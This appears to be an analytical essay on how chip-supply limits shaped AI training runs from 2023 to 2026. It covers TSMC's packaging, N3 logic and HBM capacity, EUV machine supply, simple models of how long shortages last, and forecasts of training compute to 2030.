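Large training runs still competed with other uses for GPUs after the H100 became easy to buy. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation, it would need about 320,000 H100s to finish in 90 days. Tying up around half of the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments.

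AI developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) supports this with new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

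OpenAI's budget shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It gives about $200 million as an illustrative cost for the main stage of GPT-4.5's training, but says the true cost could be closer to Grok 4's. At those costs, the final run would have taken 4 to 10 percent of the year's research computing. OpenAI could have paid for a larger run by cutting its experiments, but researchers use those experiments to find out whether a large run is likely to work.

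The five developers with the most AI computing power together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent at that time, and a smaller share a year earlier, according to Epoch AI.

### Research choices

Developers may also have seen better uses for their chips than a larger run. From about September 2024, they had a new way to improve a model after its main training, by teaching it to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the original training compute. OpenAI used them for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

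This explains a good deal about 2025 but very little about 2023, because the methods arrived 18 months after GPT-4. A related explanation does fit 2023. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute and still outperformed it. A developer that can beat GPT-4 with a run of the same size has less reason to wait for a cluster five times as large.

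The effects of research choices and chip scarcity are hard to separate, however. A lab with too few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing power, and may later describe the result as a research decision. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 small partly because it lacked the time or computing power for the experiments that a larger version would have needed.

### Runs that nobody has disclosed

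Epoch AI can list only the models it knows about. It gives no FLOP figure for several important ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, because neither published details nor benchmark scores allow a good estimate. Google had more computing power than almost anyone else in 2024, so one of its models could have broken the record before Grok 3 did. Companies also abandon runs that go badly, and the public may never hear of them.

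The lack of a known training run larger than Grok 4's is weak evidence about chip supply in 2026, because some developer has probably done one without disclosing it. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took for one. That is almost three times the compute used to train Grok 4. In November 2026 the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, enough for about nine runs of Grok 4's size in 90 days.

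### What developers would have done with more chips

The best evidence that the shortage delayed a particular run would be an internal schedule from early 2023 with a start date for a larger run, along with records showing that the building, software and data were ready and only the chips were late. No developer has published either.

Without such records, it is unclear what OpenAI or Google would have done with another 30,000 H100s in mid-2023. They might have trained a model using 10²⁶ FLOP and released it in early 2024. Or they might have used the chips to serve more customers and run more experiments, and the next large run would have waited for a new data centre anyway.

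Altman's remarks make the second history a little more likely for OpenAI, since the delays he described were almost all in products. xAI is the better candidate for the first history. It had no large product to support, it built very quickly, and it put most of its chips into one run as soon as it could get them. But xAI started only in 2023 and might not have had the money or staff to use 100,000 H100s that year.

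The shortage probably delayed the largest training runs by a few months, and probably by no more than a year. The first clusters of about 100,000 GPUs opened roughly when expected from ordinary construction times, and Grok 3 brought the record for training compute back close to its earlier trend.

### How the training predictions turned out

Five claims about training were common in 2023 or can be drawn from what people wrote then.

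| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A lack of chips would stop the largest models from growing | Grok 3 took about 17 times GPT-4's FLOP, and Grok 4 about 24 times | False |
| No developer would start a run larger than GPT-4's before 2024 | Google published Gemini Ultra in December 2023 | False, on the best estimate |
| The largest runs would grow more slowly | Growth was slow until the end of 2024, then returned almost to trend | Partly right |
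| The cost of GPUs would end the growth of giant models | Developers spent far more on later runs | False |
| The shortage was restricting training in ways outsiders could not see | The answer depends on unpublished plans | Untestable |

The second claim is based on a strict reading of Alberto Romero's word "break". Of the three claims marked false, it is the least certain to be false, and the verdict would change if Epoch AI had overestimated Gemini Ultra's training compute by a factor of 2.5. The third claim is based on a looser reading, and is only partly right because the slow growth may have had causes other than the chip shortage.

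The fourth was VentureBeat's interpretation of Altman's remark about the end of giant models. Developers were clearly willing to pay for larger runs, but it is harder to tell whether their models also gained parameters, because OpenAI and Google keep the numbers secret. Meta publishes its parameter counts, and its largest language model grew from 70 billion in July 2023 to 405 billion a year later.

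Adam D'Angelo made the last claim. He could easily have been right, since he ran a company that worked closely with AI developers, but nobody can check the claim from published figures.

People who expected training runs to keep growing made better predictions, though some were too optimistic. In the summer of 2023, Dylan Patel forecast that five to seven companies would match GPT-4's training compute within a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, seven had done so by the end of August 2024, including OpenAI. Patel also thought developers might use 125,000 H100s for one model within a year or two, and xAI used over 100,000 for Grok 3. He was wrong at the time to say that humanity could "easily" train a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. A 90-day run of that size would need almost seven million H100s, and TSMC made only one to two million in 2024.

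Altman expected OpenAI's models to double or triple in size each year, which could have meant four to nine times as much training compute each year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the compute used in the company's largest known training run grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Under Epoch AI's older estimate for GPT-4.5, that compute only tripled in two years.

Patel and Nishball expected Google to reach five times GPT-4's training FLOP by the end of 2023, about twice the current estimate for Gemini Ultra. They also expected Google to have enough computers for a run of 20 times GPT-4's FLOP by the end of 2024. Such a run takes the equivalent of about 135,000 H100s for 90 days. By November 2024, Google's data centres in Papillion and nearby Omaha together had the equivalent of 145,000 H100s. Google has not said whether it ever used them together for a single run.

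## Why some chip-supply limits give way faster than others

TSMC could increase its packaging capacity severalfold in two years because it mainly needed machines and already had a building for them. Advanced logic capacity grows more slowly because once TSMC's existing factories are full, it has to build new ones, which takes at least two to three years. Until they open, AI companies can get many more wafers only if phone and PC makers get fewer, and by 2026 those makers were running out of wafers to give up.

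### Why price explains so little

Economists usually measure how supply responds with the elasticity formula:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

If a 10 percent price rise leads producers to sell 5 percent more within a year, the one-year elasticity of supply is 0.5. This measure is useful when higher prices cause producers to expand. In the H100 shortage, however, prices often barely moved or fell.

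CoWoS capacity rose by about 160 percent during 2024. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging prices, but if they rose by 5 percent that year, the elasticity of supply was 32, and if they rose by 1 percent, it was 160. The result depends almost entirely on a small price change that had little to do with TSMC's decision to expand. For H100s, the elasticity is negative, because the typical one-year rental contract became a third cheaper between late 2023 and late 2024 while Nvidia was shipping H100s in record numbers. Rents fell because more H100s had arrived, so the negative figure doesn't measure how supply responds to price.

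Nvidia also rationed its chips, so customers competed more through larger commitments and well-known names than through higher bids. Prices responded even less to demand further up the supply chain. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that TSMC was not raising prices and that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, was raising them only for improved machines. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay, says instead that TSMC was raising prices, but adds that its chips were still a small part of the cost of a whole system.

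Binding orders matter more to TSMC than high prices because a factory has to pay for itself over many years, and an order guarantees sales for as long as it lasts. Dylan Patel said Nvidia got most of TSMC's newest capacity partly because it had signed non-cancellable orders much earlier than Google or Amazon did. When Google asked for more after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong.

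By October 2026, TSMC had sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and power supplies so it could check its customers' forecasts, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the cost of expanding depends on how quickly companies do it. For ordinary equipment and buildings, the extra cost rises with the square of the pace, so doubling the pace quadruples the extra cost. For AI computing, it rises with the fourth power, so doubling the pace multiplies it by 16. The fourth power is an assumption, chosen from a range of three to five because the chip supply chain is so hard to expand. But this approach fits the episode better than a single elasticity does, because it distinguishes adding capacity in six months from adding it in three years.

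### How long a gap lasts

A simple model of growth rates gives a better idea of how long a shortage will last. Suppose that producers can meet a share f of demand, and that supply and demand grow continuously at yearly rates s and d. After t years, producers can meet this share:

f × e^((s − d)t)

The gap closes when the share reaches 1, which happens after:

t = ln(1/f) ÷ (s − d)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which also turns a yearly multiple into a continuous growth rate. In September 2023 TSMC was trying to meet about 80 percent of demand for CoWoS, so f is 0.8. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, which makes s equal to ln 2.6, or 0.956. If demand doubled every year, d would be ln 2, or 0.693:

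t = 0.223 ÷ (0.956 − 0.693) ≈ 0.85 years

At those rates the shortage would have ended after about ten months, in July 2024. It didn't, so demand for packaging probably more than doubled. Demand had to grow by a factor of more than 2.08 (0.8 × 2.6) for any gap to remain after a year in which supply grew 2.6-fold.

If demand grows as fast as supply, s − d is zero and the gap never closes, however quickly both grow. Packaging came close to this between 2023 and 2026. On the higher estimates, TSMC's packaging capacity grew about ninefold in the three years to the end of 2026, slightly more than doubling each year. Analysts still put the shortfall at around 20 percent, so demand must have grown at about the same rate. If demand grows faster than supply, the formula gives a negative time, which means the gap is widening.

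The estimated time to close the gap depends heavily on the share of demand that suppliers can meet. Shortages make this share look smaller than it is, because worried customers order more than they need. If TSMC could actually have met 90 percent of its customers' needs in September 2023, the same growth rates would have closed the gap in less than five months.

The formula also assumes that supply starts growing at once. If producers must first spend L years building, demand keeps rising while supply stands still, and the wait becomes:

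t = L + (ln(1/f) + dL) ÷ (s − d)

At the same growth rates, a six-month delay lengthens a ten-month shortage to 2.7 years, and a two-year delay lengthens it to more than eight years. Demand would be unlikely to keep doubling for eight years if customers could not get the chips. Still, the calculation shows how much an available empty building can shorten a shortage, because otherwise the shortage grows during two years of construction before the first new machine runs.

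An accelerator needs several inputs, and s has to be the growth rate of the scarcest. A calculator for a Stanford course, used to teach AI computing, follows the same rule and sets the growth rate of the whole supply to that of the slowest-growing input.

### Packaging, memory and logic compared

The table compares the three inputs on the points that decide how soon supply can start growing and how long it can continue.

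| | CoWoS packaging | High-bandwidth memory | Advanced logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Almost none in 2023, but TSMC had a new building and some reusable machines | Idle ordinary memory lines in 2023; none by 2026 | Over 30 percent of N5 idle in 2023; N3 full in 2026 |
| Time to build a new factory | About three years at Zhunan | Several years | Two to three years, or four to five with planning and permits |
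| Wait for machines | Three to six months in 2023; at least seven to nine in 2026 | Probably over a year for the most advanced | 12 to 18 months for the most advanced |
| Suppliers | Mostly TSMC; contractors and Intel were adding capacity by 2026 | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | TSMC, with about 90 percent; Samsung and Intel |
| Willingness to invest | TSMC doubled capacity while cutting spending elsewhere | Low after the 2023 glut, high by 2026 | Low in 2023 and 2024, high by 2026 |

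A new packaging factory takes about as long to build as a logic factory, so luck was a large part of TSMC's speed in 2023: it had started the Zhunan factory well before ChatGPT. Packaging is also much simpler than making chips. A wafer on N3, the "three-nanometre" process that followed N5, needs about 70 rounds of patterning. About 20 of these require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to Patel, and only ASML's machines can produce it in a factory.

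Published estimates of how long it takes to build a logic factory vary because they measure different things. TSMC's C.C. Wei gave two to three years in January 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years. Epoch AI estimated four to five years in 2025 by adding time for permits and other preparation to about three years of construction. It thought TSMC could expand an existing factory in about two years, including the wait for machines and the time to get them working well.

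As the single dominant supplier, TSMC can plan packaging and logic together. The three memory companies have to guess what their competitors will do, and after the 2023 glut each had good reason to fear that they would all expand at once.

### Taking capacity from other users

A company can take capacity from other customers much faster than it can build its own, because the factory and machines already exist. How much AI chip designers can gain this way depends on how much they already use.

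Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. To estimate the supply of these wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its N3 and N5 processes by the likely price of a wafer, then added about a tenth for other manufacturers. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for chips sold in 2025. From the number of each company's chips and the area of silicon in each one, it estimated that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

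If total output stays fixed, the most that AI companies can multiply their supply by displacing everyone else is:

largest possible increase = 1 ÷ AI's current share

AI companies used 12 percent of the wafers, so they could in principle get about eight times as many by taking over other buyers' share. They already used 90 percent of the packaging and could get only 1.1 times as much that way, so almost all further growth had to come from new equipment. HBM is a partial exception. AI companies already bought nearly all of it, but memory makers could still produce more by taking wafers from ordinary memory, and they did so until ordinary memory became scarce too.

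The other 88 percent of logic wafers includes some that went into AI chips, because Epoch AI did not track designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. Epoch AI also says in its FAQ that all three inputs have been tight since 2023. That describes 2026 well, but it is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its N5 capacity in mid-2023.

### The scarcity of N3 wafers

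*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from March, named TSMC's N3 process as one of the biggest limits on AI computing. Phone and PC chips had filled most of the N3 lines until 2026, when the main AI chip designers all converged on the process. Nvidia was moving from Blackwell, which uses the N5 family, to Rubin, which uses N3. Google's and Amazon's newest accelerators also use N3, as do many of the ordinary processors and networking chips that surround them.

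Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. At 60 percent, taking all the remaining output from other customers would increase AI's supply by a factor of at most 1.67, and at 86 percent by at most 1.16. Epoch AI's estimate of 12 percent for 2025 left much more output to take, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI's also covers N5 and counts only accelerators.

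An illustration shows how growth would slow. Epoch AI's documentation suggests that TSMC's quarterly N3 output rose by a third during 2025, from about 300,000 wafers to 400,000. Suppose that total output grows by a third every year from 2026:

| Year | AI's share of N3 | Growth in AI's wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | rises from 60 to 86 percent | 91 percent |
| 2028 | rises from 86 to 100 percent | 55 percent |
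| 2029 | stays at 100 percent | 33 percent |

Even with TSMC adding capacity at the same pace throughout, AI's supply would grow more slowly each year until it grew only as fast as that capacity. In practice, phone makers would keep some N3 wafers, so the slowdown could come earlier. Designers will also move to N2, the next process, and UDN reports that TSMC expects to more than double its N2 output in 2027.

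Phones are the most likely source of extra wafers. Chiam and colleagues reported that Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders expecting phone sales to grow slightly in 2026. But expensive memory was raising phone prices, and a drop in sales of more than 10 percent was starting to look likely. The memory shortage could therefore free some logic wafers for AI, though it also made accelerators harder to finish.

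They calculated that moving 5 percent of the year's 437,000 phone wafers to AI would let TSMC make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs, and moving 25 percent would let it make about 700,000 more. At that rate, moving all of the phone wafers would yield about 2.8 million. Each extra GPU would also need packaging and HBM.

Falling sales of phones and PCs would also free memory capacity for HBM. If shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the memory they no longer needed would equal nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

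TSMC gains from giving AI chips priority because accelerators are large, need complex packaging and sell for more than phone chips. Its AI chip customers had also made multi-year commitments. But Dylan Patel said TSMC preferred to give Amazon wafers for ordinary server processors rather than for accelerators, because it expected demand for the processors to be steadier.

By the third quarter of 2026, smartphones provided only 21 percent of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, provided 68 percent (Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026)). Some phone makers could still give up wafers, but they were a much smaller source than in 2023.

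### Was logic or packaging the tighter limit?

In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that CoWoS was easing and that logic had become the main bottleneck. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Demand may have changed in those four months, or packaging and logic may have been short at the same time, as they would be if TSMC's plans were accurate. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects to make, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package.

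Packaging had more alternative suppliers than advanced logic did. Nvidia had used the contractor Amkor to package some H200s for China, and Google and Amazon were adopting Intel's packaging technology for some of their chips. Samsung and Intel could also make advanced logic, but switching to them takes years because a designer has to adapt its chip to a different manufacturing process.

The logic shortage may have been smaller than the 2023 packaging shortage but harder to end. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimated demand for leading-edge wafers in mid-2026 at 110 to 120 percent of capacity, which puts f between 0.83 and 0.91. At the middle of that range, if supply grew by a third a year and demand by a quarter, the gap would take more than two years to close. The CoWoS gap in the earlier example was larger but would have closed in only ten months, because supply was growing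 so much faster than demand.

In a March interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that TSMC could use its older factories to make AI chips on the seven-nanometre process that Nvidia had used for the A100. Dylan Patel thought this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but warned that comparing single chips understates how much performance would be lost, because large models run across many chips and moving data between them is slow. On two large models, he said, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation when each user received 100 tokens a second, even though both use the N5 family of processes. Better links between chips can evidently matter more than a newer process, but he did not think designers could reproduce all of the latest improvements on older wafers.

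### Why TSMC invested late

TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, while the cloud companies were rapidly increasing theirs. It rose by 37 percent in 2025, to $41 billion, and only then passed its earlier peak. The low spending in 2023 and 2024 partly caused the 2026 shortage of logic chips.

When Wei announced another spending increase in January 2026, he admitted that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real and said a mistake would be "a big disaster". He also said that spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's, so TSMC was investing for 2028 and 2029.

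Stratechery argues that this caution is rational for TSMC but expensive for everyone else. Nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs come from its factories and machines, and it must pay them even when orders fall. TSMC therefore takes most of the loss if it builds too much. If it builds too little, it gives up some profit, but cloud companies lose much more in revenue they could have earned with more chips. The essay concludes that customer complaints will not change this, and that TSMC will take more risk only if Samsung or Intel could take business away from it.

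TSMC has since become bolder about spending while still dominating the market, which suggests that long commitments from customers can also persuade it to invest. It raised its 2026 budget from the $52 billion to $56 billion announced in January to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects spending to keep rising through 2028. Competition may have played a part too, as Wei said in October that he had no intention to "leave food on the table for others".

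By then TSMC was trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, instead of the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, an additional N3 factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan sometime in 2028. Wei still described the gap between supply and demand as large (UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026)).

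### The machines behind the factories

New buildings are useful only if TSMC and the memory makers can fill them with machines. Dylan Patel expects ASML's EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. ASML can make about 70 a year, and he thinks it will make only a little over 100 a year by 2030.

He estimated how many machines AI needs by starting with the Rubin chips for a data centre that uses one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large power station produces. The chips require about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 wafers of memory. At 20 EUV exposures each, the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million, and all the wafers together need about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time completes about 590,000 exposures a year:

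2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

He rounds this to three and a half machines, which cost about $1.2 billion, compared with around $50 billion for the whole data centre. By 2030 chipmakers should have about 700 EUV machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, Dylan Patel used a figure of 30 gigawatts for the computing capacity added that year. The supply of EUV machines would therefore still allow a lot of growth, but much of it would again depend on taking capacity from phones and PCs.

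Dylan Patel thinks ASML doesn't build far more machines, despite the money at stake, mainly because each company in the supply chain plans for less demand than its customer does. AI developers ask for a certain amount of computing, Nvidia orders somewhat fewer chips than that would take, and some suppliers further back prepare for only half that amount. Suppliers are also slow to learn that demand has risen. In March Patel said that Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors, had not tried to expand much. By August Zeiss had accepted that it would need to supply mirrors for about 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, which he thought was still too few.

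A company could pay Zeiss to expand faster, and Dylan Patel agreed that $10 billion would make a difference. He did not expect anyone to do it before 2029, because money for investment was already scarce. He forecast that the AI industry would invest about $2 trillion in 2027, while AI developers would have only hundreds of billions in revenue. An investor would also have to make similar payments to many other companies, since ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies.

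### Forecasts to 2030 and beyond

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the world's chip factories could support by 2030. It assumed that about a fifth of advanced wafers would go to data-centre GPUs, that one developer would own 10 to 40 percent of those GPUs, and that a run would last two to nine months. It also assumed that developers would use about 80 percent of their computing power for training. Its middle estimate was a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP on the equivalent of 100 million H100s. That is about 43,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training run used.

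Epoch AI estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range was wide mainly because nobody knew how quickly packaging and HBM production would grow, but even the low end was nearly 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI expected electricity to limit training before chips did.

Epoch AI did not expect the supply of logic wafers to be the main problem. It noted that Nvidia might one day outbid phone companies for most of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, as Apple had once taken about 90 percent of N3, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026, AI was already taking most of N3's output. This shift lets AI chip supply grow faster in the short run than Epoch AI assumed, but leaves less room for growth later. Epoch AI calculated that if chipmakers used all of TSMC's N5 and newer capacity for GPUs, total computing power would be only about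 ten times larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030, as long as investment continues. This adds little independent support, because the report cites one study for its main figures and gives the same range for a single company's share of AI chips, 10 to 40 percent, that Epoch AI used.

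Both forecasts depend on large developers getting a growing share of the world's chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued and the largest run took equally long each year, its share of the world's computing power would double annually. A share of 2 percent would become 64 percent in five years. Developers can increase their share for a while by displacing other users of AI chips, just as AI companies displace phone makers, but a run's share can't exceed 100 percent.

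Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about 30 percent of new computing power in 2026 and would get 40 to 50 percent in 2027. He thought they could reach 70 or 80 percent in 2028 only by paying far more than current prices, and that Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell them that much.

In 2025 Epoch AI argued, more pessimistically, that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in computing all at once, because they don't know whether it will make money. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because a big enough order of GPUs needs a new data centre and the largest plans need new chip factories.

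Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth by around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used more of their existing chips for training.

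The two arguments are compatible. The 2024 forecast estimated how many chips factories could make if customers were willing to pay, and explicitly left out whether they would be. The 2025 argument was mostly about how fast customers would commit their money. So far, cloud companies have been less cautious than the 2025 argument predicted. Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend about $600 billion that year, and that Google was already making deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. TSMC behaved much more as Epoch AI expected. It waited for firm evidence of demand, and then needed years to turn its money into wafers.

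Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not considered how long it takes to train workers. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt examined this in a 2025 workshop paper, *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, and found that a lack of skilled people would probably keep total computing capacity below 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. More money can't remove this limit quickly, because new engineers need years of experience. Dylan Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss, all highly specialised, work on the optics for EUV machines.

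However, the ceiling is a total of 10³⁶ FLOP, about a million times the training run that Epoch AI thought possible in 2030. It rules out only the most extreme forecasts for the next decade, and Negele and colleagues themselves considered a large expansion of chip production plausible.
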